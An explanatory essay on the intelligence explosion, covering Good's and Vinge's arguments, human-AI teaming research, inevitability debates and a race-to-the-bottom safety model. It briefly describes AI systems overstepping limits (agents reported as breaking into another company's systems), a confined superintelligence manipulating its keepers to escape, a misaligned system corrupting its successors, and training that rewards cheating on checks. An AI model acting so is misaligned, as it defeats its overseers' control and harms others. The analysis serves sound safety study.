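# Steering a possible intelligence explosion through early research choices

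## What is an intelligence explosion, and what could be changed about it?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Nobody has shown that one has begun. For decades the idea appeared mostly in speculative essays and science fiction. In September 2026, twenty-two researchers, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, asked governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

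Much of the debate about an intelligence explosion is over whether it will happen and whether anyone can stop it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that it will probably happen whatever any one person or company decides, but that choices made beforehand can still change how it turns out. This view combines several claims, which makes it harder to assess than it looks.

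### Good's argument

The basic argument is older than Vinge's essay and comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

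The argument depends mostly on the word "all" in the definition. A machine that is better than people at programming, but not at judging which experiment deserves a month of computer time, does not meet the definition, and the speed of designing the next machine would still depend on people. The argument also doesn't establish how much each machine would improve on the last. The improvements might get smaller with each new machine, and progress would then level off.

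Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably didn't. By "explosive" he meant only "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and he guessed that the explosion would happen in 1978. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

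Good wrote in his 1965 paper that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Whether people gain from the explosion depends on this condition, but the explosion itself does not, since a machine that nobody controls could design successors just as well. The condition applies to the first machine, which is the only one in the series that people design. Good wrote of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If the whole series is to be docile, the makers of the first machine have to ensure it, with whatever help that machine gives them.

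Good did not conclude that anyone should wait. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

### A loop with people in it

The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" is. At an AI company, the whole combination of people, AI systems, computers and tests improves, although the name suggests a single program that rewrites its own code. Researchers and AI systems propose changes to the data, the algorithms or the code, and AI systems write most of the code for trying them out. Computers run the experiments, and tests show which changes helped. A training run, which can take three months or more, then builds the useful changes into a new model, which researchers use in the next round.

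Any part of this loop can delay the rest. Chan and colleagues list four sources of friction: diminishing returns to research as the easy ideas run out, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that unavoidably take time. They focus on software improvements because a developer can use a better AI system almost at once, whereas a better chip requires years of manufacturing and construction first.

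Writers disagree about how much of the work machines must do before the term applies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor without human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies it to the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, whether or not people also take part. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it more broadly still, including cases where people do almost all of the work, where an AI system builds an entirely new system without changing its own files, and where the gains quickly fizzle out. Ord's usage is the most convenient of the three because it distinguishes the loop of AI helping to improve AI, which already exists, from an explosion, which is one possible result.

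Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical research, points out that repeated optimisation counts as recursive only if a gain strengthens the system's capacity to produce further gains. A program that repeatedly tunes a chess engine gets a better engine, but the process isn't recursive unless the program also gets better at tuning. By contrast, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems select or create better training data for the next generation, which they think is plausibly happening already. Wen finds that systems have improved the way they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study yet establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

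### Two meanings of "singularity"

Futurists use "singularity" to mean the break in history that an intelligence explosion would cause. Vinge thought the arrival of superhuman intellect was its essence, and that even a great burst of technology would not count as a singularity without it.

In mathematics a singularity is growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord sets out the standard model. Let $A$ be some measure of AI capability and let its rate of growth depend on its present level:

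$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $k$ is a constant, and the returns parameter $r$ measures how strongly present capability raises the rate of further improvement. When $r = 1$, capability grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. When $r$ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, if $r = 2$ and both $k$ and the starting level equal 1, capability doubles after half a unit of time, again after another quarter, again after another eighth, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time, so capability grows without limit as the end of that unit approaches.

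Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes a real system would reach infinity at a finite date. Researchers usually expect the model to stop matching reality before the date of the singularity, but it can still describe a large part of the growth well. Genewein and colleagues add that frictions in finite systems typically bend such growth into an S-shaped curve long before then. Some growth paths also outrun every exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date. Ord's simplest example replaces $A^r$ with $A \log A$.

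Steep exponential growth could radically change the course of human history without a mathematical singularity, the point where a growth model's curve becomes vertical. By itself, such a point mainly indicates where the model fails. An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it, requires only that years of progress happen in months.

### Whether, when, how fast and in what direction

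People who talk about "doing something" about an intelligence explosion may have any of four changes in mind.

An action might change whether an explosion happens at all. One example is a worldwide ban on automated AI research, if it held. Altman and Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, came close to this when they proposed industry-wide limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But the limits they propose could rise as safety techniques improve, so such limits would mostly affect when an explosion happens.

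A pause can also delay an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. Whether one company's pause causes any overall delay depends on what its competitors do in the meantime.

The speed of an intelligence explosion could also be changed without changing when it starts. Ord mentions a limit on how much capability may increase per month, which would stretch the explosion over a longer period.

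Direction covers what the resulting systems value, who controls them and what options people keep. Ord warns that once AI systems build their successors, a single system with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt all the later ones. If researchers found and corrected that system before giving it any part in the work, the explosion might begin on the same date and run at the same speed, but every later system would be different. Good also had a view about control. He wanted there to be only one of these machines in the end, with the United Nations in charge of it.

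A single act can change several of these at once. A year's delay may also alter the direction if researchers spend the year on safety rather than waiting. In their advice to governments, Chan and colleagues discuss pacing automated AI research separately from steering it, and their tools for steering include tax incentives, prizes and grants of computing power for safety work. Proving that no company can stop an explosion would not show whether companies can influence where it leads.

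### Early research choices

An early research choice is a decision about what AI research to do, in what order, by what method or how openly, made before AI systems do most AI research. They do not seem to have reached that stage. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its AI agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and people were still central to the work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found capability scores rising at about 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, mostly because of AI, though human researchers remained in control, as The Indian Express reported.

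The most obvious early choice is what to work on. According to OpenAI's records, its staff spent 77 percent more workweeks on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend) in September 2026 than in January. The increase came partly from new staff and partly from researchers who moved from other projects. It grew faster after July, when the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Workweeks measure effort and can't show whether any system became safer.

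Researchers also choose whether to train a model on demonstrations by people or to let it attempt a task and reinforce the attempts that pass an automatic check. Chan and colleagues report that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on the second method, partly because people may struggle to demonstrate anything useful to a system that is better than they are. The choice might affect the direction an intelligence explosion takes, because demonstrations carry over human habits, including bad ones, while training against a check rewards whatever passes it, which may include cheating.

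Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and interviews with staff, but kept the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to hold back information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publication risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also cited commercial sensitivity, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The redactions may slow Anthropic's rivals, but outsiders cannot easily judge whether the secrecy was worth it without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

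### The view as four claims

With these terms in hand, the view that Vinge put forward comes to this:

1. An intelligence explosion is likely whatever any one actor does.
2. Its direction is not fixed in advance.
3. Some early research choices affect the direction in which AI is heading when the explosion starts.
4. The effect lasts: early differences survive the explosion and do not wash out.

The first claim concerns single actors, and leaves room for the possibility that many governments acting together could prevent an explosion.

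Each of the four claims can be true while the other three are false, as long as the fourth covers any early difference, whatever its cause. An explosion could be coming, but every route could lead to the same place because competition favours the same kind of system each time. The direction could be open, but wars, elections and luck could settle it. Researchers could thoroughly shape the first systems, only for the effects to disappear within a few generations of systems. Early differences could last, but researchers could be unable to create any because commercial pressure pushes every laboratory to the same starting point. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence.

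Early research choices could matter even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, since a person who gives an explosion a one in ten chance can still care a great deal about which way it would go. The likelihood does affect where to put effort, because anyone who thinks a single company could prevent a dangerous explosion will probably want to try that first. For early research choices to matter, the direction of an explosion must still be open, some research choice must affect it, and the effect must last. Someone who gives each of these conditions an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance of all three at about 51 percent.

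## What did Vernor Vinge argue in 1993, and what came of the research he proposed?

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In the abstract he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He thought people couldn't avoid such progress but might be able to guide events so that they survived. To help with this, he recommended research mostly in intelligence amplification, which means using technology to make people more capable rather than building machines that think on their own.

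### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge started from the observation that computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. He saw four ways technology could produce a greater-than-human intelligence: computers might become intelligent themselves, large networks and their users might together become intelligent, people might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he still held to those dates in 2010.

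He argued by analogy that runaway progress would follow. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, in which each variation is tested in the world, while people can test ideas in their heads, often thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such mental experiments much faster still would bring a similar jump and, as in Good's argument, could design even more intelligent machines. The analogy covers only the speed of thinking, though, and a machine that thinks faster would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

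Vinge allowed that none of this might happen. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most of their colleagues believed, in which case the brain was up to ten billion times as powerful as the computers of 1992. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with notes from 2003, Vinge (2013) added what he had come to see as the strongest objection, that nobody would manage to write the software. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in hardware would give only linear progress in what computers can do.

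In replies to his critics from about 1998, Vinge also said he would consider a singularity (a break in history) likely if engineers began to get results from powerful hardware through unpredictable, biological methods instead of ordinary software engineering. That prediction has held up well. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose abilities come from training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote line by line.

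Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so anyone who forbids it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if all the world's governments understood the danger and were in deadly fear of it. His argument supports this less well than the much weaker claim that no single company or country can stop an explosion. If one country bans the research, others can still do it. But if every government enforces the ban, only people who can hide the work could continue, and their chances depend on how much equipment it requires, which Vinge did not discuss.

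### Why he rejected confinement and built-in rules

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers or rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. While the masters spend one minute on a message, the prisoner has nearly two years to plan the next one. Over time, he thought, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

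This prisoner differs from the masters only in speed, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. He expected strong superhumanity to differ in kind, and doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. The prisoner example assumes that the machine wants to get out and that its masters act on advice they can't check. Masters who asked only for answers they could verify would be safer but would get less use from it.

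Vinge thought that rules built into the machine's mind would fail for another reason. In his view, any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

This last argument is also a problem for his own proposal. If competition eliminates safe machines because they are less capable, it should also eliminate the results of any nudge that reduces capability. Those results could last only if the nudge reduced capability very little or brought some advantage of its own. Intelligence amplification looked like a good candidate because people already wanted better tools for other reasons.

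### The avalanche

Vinge took the bad outcomes seriously. They included human extinction and, worse in his view, a world in which superhuman minds treat people as people treat animals. Then he turned to what people could still do:

> "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things."

Vinge wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so can make events less hostile to themselves. He admitted that, as with starting an avalanche, people may not know which nudge is the right one.

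The comparison shows that a small cause can set off a large event, but not that it can steer one. A skier who starts an avalanche usually doesn't control its path, which depends on the slope. A nudge can matter in Vinge's sense only if the course of the event depends on how it started, and Vinge gives no separate argument for this in the 1993 essay.

In notes from 2003, Vinge wrote that whether planning can help may depend on the speed of the transition. A "hard takeoff" would be over in a few hundred hours, and he said this was the kind of event he had compared to an avalanche in 1993. He thought it would be very hard to plan for, especially if it came at the end of an arms race between two states. A "soft takeoff" would take decades or even more than a century, which would leave time for planning and careful experiments.

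In the replies of about 1998, Vinge said he expected a very fast transition and hoped for a slow one. So nudges would help most in a slow transition, which he thought less likely. He still took a fast transition seriously in a 2008 essay, which Gizmodo quoted. He based the possibility partly on how quickly malicious programs such as the Slammer worm spread across the internet, and partly on how much faster early humans could change the world than other animals could.

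### The nudge that Vinge favoured

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI alone. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so adding to one ought to be easier than working out what it is and then building one from scratch. He wanted researchers to see work on networks and interfaces as just as profound as AI research, and potentially as wild, but he did not want AI research cut.

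Most of his projects were within reach of an ordinary computer science department in 1993. Researchers could build displays that let a person's intuition guide work normally left to machines, such as searching a space of many dimensions for the best solution. Artists could work more closely with graphics programs. Organisers could admit teams of people and computers to chess tournaments, which might encourage work on such teams just as admitting computers had encouraged work on chess programs. Vinge noticed when he reread Good that Good had suggested such teams in 1965.

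Vinge also proposed projects on how people get information and work together. He wanted access to computers and networks away from a desk, and decision-support programs that took guidance from the user as well as giving advice. He wanted group software that made a team more effective than its members, for example by separating each person's expertise from their ego. He also wanted people to treat the whole internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought the internet was advancing faster than anything else on the list and might bring about the singularity first.

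The last group involved direct links to the nervous system. Vinge began with artificial limbs wired to nerves. He thought a slow link to the brain might also be feasible, since people learn flexibly enough that the electrodes might not need to hit exact targets. Even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients a great deal. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but would need a huge web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding such a link to an adult brain without displacing an existing connection looked harder, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the electronics.

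Vinge wrote that this survey had not turned up the clearly safer approaches he had hoped for. He was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. One early reader had objected that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolved aggression, and that a machine designed from scratch might be much more benign than a person with superhuman powers.

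Twelve years later, Vinge (2005) made a stronger case for intelligence amplification, presenting it in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* as a way of trying for a soft takeoff. He said it might not slow the transition, but could help researchers keep up with events near the end and keep some control over them. He also repeated the objection about human aggression, which he credited to his friend Mike Gannis, and called it valid. To reduce the danger, he suggested that governments and others strongly encourage public research on amplification, since nobody could ban secret military research, and that as many people as possible share in the benefits. Neither suggestion removes the aggression, but both make it harder for one small group to get far ahead of everyone else. By 2010 his view of amplification also depended on its speed. Vinge (2010) said that extreme amplification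 would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, but that it could also come gradually.

### What happened to human-computer teams

Chess was an early test of the idea. In 1998, a year after IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten him, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0, so the machines seem to have cancelled out much of his advantage. In 2005 two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their skill was in managing the programs, and for some years such teams were evidence that a person could improve a strong engine's play.

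The human partner was useful only for a while, after chess engines became strong enough to help and before they became too strong for a person to improve on. Engines are now so much stronger than any person that a player who overrules one will usually make the move worse. Top correspondence chess games, in which players may use engines, now almost all end in draws.

Chess is one game, with exact rules and a clear result. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked at a much wider range of tasks, including classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. From 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, they kept the 74 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.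 The difference was small but statistically significant, with a Hedges' g of −0.23. Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by how much scores usually vary.

The average combines two opposite effects. Adding the AI improved the result where people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse where the AI was better. If this pattern holds, people will stop being useful partners in one task after another as AI improves, as happened in chess. MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone works, also lists creating content among the tasks where combinations do best, which gives some support to Vinge's idea about art.

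A newer analysis of the same 74 papers is more hopeful. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) point out that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

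When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, teams scored 0.31 below the better partner. When they got both, teams scored 0.30 above it. The second figure rests on only 24 comparisons, and its 95 percent range runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so some other difference between the studies may explain the gap. In three studies with more detailed data, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were if they had useful signals to learn from. But someone who only learns to follow the AI can at best match it, so a team can beat the AI only if the person can catch its mistakes.

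These experiments measured performance, whereas Vinge's argument in 2005 was mainly about control. A human-machine team that does slightly worse than the machine alone might still be worth having if it keeps people in charge. But his own argument about competition implies that companies and armies would be under pressure to drop the slower human partner. So the performance results matter to his proposal unless something restrains that competition.

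### What happened to the networks and brain links

Smartphones gave people portable access to computers, and the internet became part of everyday life. Both made people more capable in Vinge's broad sense, since he counted any improvement in access to information as a gain in intelligence. But the internet, which Vinge had listed as a way to amplify people, also supplied much of the text on which developers later trained language models. He had said that advances in amplifying human intelligence would often have uses in AI, and vice versa. This overlap makes it hard to say which of the two a given project favours.

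Brain interfaces have advanced mainly as medicine. By the mid-2020s surgeons had implanted electrodes that let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce text and speech by attempting the movements. This is close to the modest end of Vinge's list, helping patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus, but far from his million-bit connection. Restoring a lost ability is also different from making a healthy person more intelligent than anyone else, and so far these devices have not given people a way to keep up with AI.

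### Choosing a nudge thirty years early

Vinge's choice depended on a guess about how long a person would remain a useful partner for a machine, which nobody could check in 1993. In chess, it turned out to be a matter of years. If people had relied entirely on amplification because of the 1998 match or the 2005 tournament, they would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even though the results were accurate.

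It's also doubtful that his advice had much effect. The projects that did best were portable access, which he said already attracted lots of effort because of its commercial value, and the internet, which he said was already advancing fastest. Both would almost certainly have gone ahead without his essay. Competition limits nudges in two ways, since work that puts its users at a disadvantage tends to lose out, while work that benefits them may happen anyway. A nudge is useful when an idea would be profitable but nobody has tried it yet, or when two approaches are about equally attractive and a little encouragement could decide which one people pursue.

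None of this proves that early choices cannot work. Vinge claimed only that amplification might give people more options, and perhaps it has, in ways that are hard to measure. A researcher choosing in 2026 can also run experiments on systems that resemble the ones in question, which Vinge could not. His advice on planning still seems sensible. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told programmers to work out several credible scenarios and watch for signs of which one was coming true, rather than trust any single grand projection. Someone who had treated amplification that way in 1993 would have funded some of it, followed the chess results, and moved on when human help no longer improved the engines' play.

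### Who took up the idea

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both later developed Vinge's view, commented on it in the exchange of about 1998. Vinge felt strongly drawn to Yudkowsky's argument that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, and distrusted it partly because it attracted him. He noted that many successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true.

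In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky asked how to design goals that an AI would keep while it rewrote its own code. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) that broad principles such as joy, growth and choice would survive repeated self-modification better than specific rules, and he later drew up nine practical proposals with Joel Pitt. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished limits on an AI's abilities and values from limits on its contact with the world, and proposed developing such systems inside a simulated world first. Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) how people could set the initial conditions of an intelligence explosion so that they would survive it, and argued for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

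## Could an intelligence explosion be prevented or delayed?

Vinge argued that competition makes an intelligence explosion inevitable, because whoever forbids the research leaves it to somebody else. Later writers have given other reasons for thinking it will happen whatever people decide. Some claim only that the capability will arrive eventually, while others claim that it will also take much the same form whatever anyone does. Their critics mostly accept that the incentives are strong, but doubt that incentives alone determine the outcome. Whether people could choose not to have an explosion is a separate question from whether one is technically possible.

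### Arguments that it will come anyway

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that there are several possible routes to an intelligence explosion, so if one fails, another may still succeed. These routes include faster hardware, better algorithms, larger datasets, progress in neuroscience, and scanning a brain and running it as software. If there were five independent routes, each with a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 83 percent.

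The routes aren't independent, however. A shortage of money or computing power would hold back several of them at once, and so would a ban that covered them all. Muehlhauser and Salamon themselves listed societal collapse and disinclination among the factors that could slow progress. Having many routes protects against a technical dead end, but much less against a decision not to pursue any of them.

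Bostrom (2009) proposed more generally, in *The Future of Humanity*, that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". He called this the technological completion conjecture. On his view, funding decisions can bring some capabilities forward and push others back, but general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes even a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort succeeds.

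This is a serious problem for proposals to ban only AI research. Better chips, mathematics and brain science would keep making AI easier to build. The conjecture's condition concerns science and technology as a whole, so a ban on one field doesn't meet it.

But the conjecture has no date in it, so it is compatible with a delay of five hundred years. Bostrom gave two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort, or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed. Governments could cause the second outcome by permanently enforcing a ban. He also distinguished having a capability from using it. An intelligence explosion is an event, so people could in principle know how to start one and not do so. He thought the results of technological completion might depend on the order in which technologies arrive,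 the laws and cultures around them, individual choices and chance.

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, make a much stronger claim in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They say that nothing people choose now will do much to change which technologies humanity develops, in what order or in what way. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival at the valley floor.

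Barnett and colleagues draw much of their evidence from simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain built jet engines separately and ran them within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than ten thousand years apart, both had irrigation, currency, monumental buildings, bureaucracies and a concept of zero.

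These cases are good evidence that whether an invention appears rarely depends on a single inventor. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But Hall and Héroult were both trying to smelt it, and nobody was trying to stop them, so their success is weak evidence about what happens when societies try to refuse a technology. The list also includes only things that people did invent, so it leaves out any technology that every society could have built but none did.

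Convergence also looks weaker when the details matter. Barnett and colleagues treat the use of clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt and bark paper in Mesoamerica for writing as local variation around a common result. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the variation may be the important part for somebody who wants to know what an AI system will value or who will control it.

In the essay, Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody can renounce a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. They say people could give up nuclear power with little loss because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do a similar job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed because people smuggled out the designs, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years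 in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but reply that cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage.

That qualification makes the thesis more plausible, but leaves few cases to test it on. Nuclear weapons are the best test case, and they only partly fit the thesis. Nine states have them, but many others could build them and have not, and South Africa built several and then gave them up. The essay also concedes that delay and regulation may be possible, which is most of what many advocates of a slowdown want.

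In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher Kulveit objects that the argument treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. A civilisation that became better at acting on its intentions could choose among technologies. The history of aluminium and telephones doesn't rule this out, though Kulveit shows only that it is possible. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago argues that people can decide which technologies come first even if they can't abolish any.

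### What a race does to safety

Competition can also make an explosion more dangerous without determining whether it happens. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this effect, in which $n$ teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability $c$ between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, then chooses only its safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

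Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Take the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Everybody chooses the same $s$, and each team wins with probability $1/n$. If one team then reduces its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. It also loses something, because it might have won anyway and would now have a riskier AI. That costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the loss balance when

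$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, teams choose less safety as their number grows, because each team is less likely to win and its precautions matter only if it wins. With $\mu = 1$, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two bitter enemies ($e = 1$) and 80 percent for five.

Now suppose each team knows the others' capabilities, and the strongest team leads the next by $\Delta$. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, where $s$ is the leader's safety. Winning that way would be worth about $s - \Delta$ to the runner-up, while losing is worth $s(1 - e)$. The two are equal when $s = \Delta/e$, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead of a bitter enemy ($e = 1$) therefore takes a 90 percent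 risk of disaster. If neither team knew the other's capability, the size of the gap could not affect their choices.

In the remaining case each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the largest risks, since they expect to lose anyway, and sometimes the strongest team in the race is still a weak one. The formulas give these chances of disaster when $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
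|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team is less likely to come first among many. Letting teams know each other's capabilities can also be safer than keeping them private when both the importance of capability relative to risk-taking ($\mu$) and the enmity between teams ($e$) are low.

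The model assumes that the first AI decides everything, that every team dislikes every other equally, and that each team knows how much its precautions improve safety. More important here, it also assumes that no team can stay out of the race, that the teams can't sign an enforceable treaty, and that no government can stop them. Because the model assumes a race, it isn't evidence that one is unavoidable. It shows how teams that would all prefer to avoid a disaster could still make one likely once they are racing.

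Armstrong and colleagues thought people could change the conditions of the race. Teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. They also suggested directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage, which in the model means a higher $\mu$. If two teams are bitter enemies and know neither their own capability nor the other's, raising $\mu$ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 50 percent to zero. Real research is unlikely to give such a clean result, but this is the kind of early research choice that Vinge's view requires, because it changes the outcome of the race without stopping it.

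### Technologies that people have declined

Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, argued that AI would lead to greater-than-human AI and then to something far beyond it, unless something intervened, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention. He concluded that the main barriers were likely to be "obstacles of motivation rather than obstacles of capacity". People who could start an intelligence explosion might not want to, or might stop others. The machines might also decline to build their successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they saw no benefit for themselves.

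Chalmers accepted most of the technical argument but still thought the outcome depended on the motivations of people and machines. How much hope this leaves for preventing an intelligence explosion depends on how people have behaved in the past.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, collected examples of technologies and research that people have held back. American regulators kept researchers from testing strep A vaccines on people from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about half a million people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to halt some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and then drew up rules for the rest. Grace also lists nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning.

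Her most useful example is the genetic modification of people. It could make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even though no treaty binds them all. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him. Barnett and colleagues would reply that such a programme takes a generation to produce benefits, which is a fair point, since AI brings revenue within months. The vaccine case is harder for them to dismiss because the benefits would have been large and fairly quick, although they would have gone mostly to patients rather than to a rival army or company.

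Some of these refusals were probably mistakes, but they are still evidence that societies can forgo valuable things for decades. However, the list includes no case in which people abandoned a technology as profitable as AI after several rich companies and two rival superpowers had already invested deeply in it.

Grace also questions whether racing is in anyone's interest, since a country gains nothing by being first to build a system that kills its own citizens. The teams in the race model still race because each has some chance of succeeding safely and may dislike its rival enough to take the risk. They would have much less reason to race if that chance were close to zero, or if they stopped seeing each other's success as a disaster.

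Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, described one way Chalmers's motivational obstacles might arise. People could build an AI with slightly more than human intelligence and powers of surveillance, and have it prevent anyone from building a more powerful one. It could do this forever, or only until people understood how to make the transition go well. Goertzel thought that people might come to want such a system as protection against nanotechnology and synthetic biology too.

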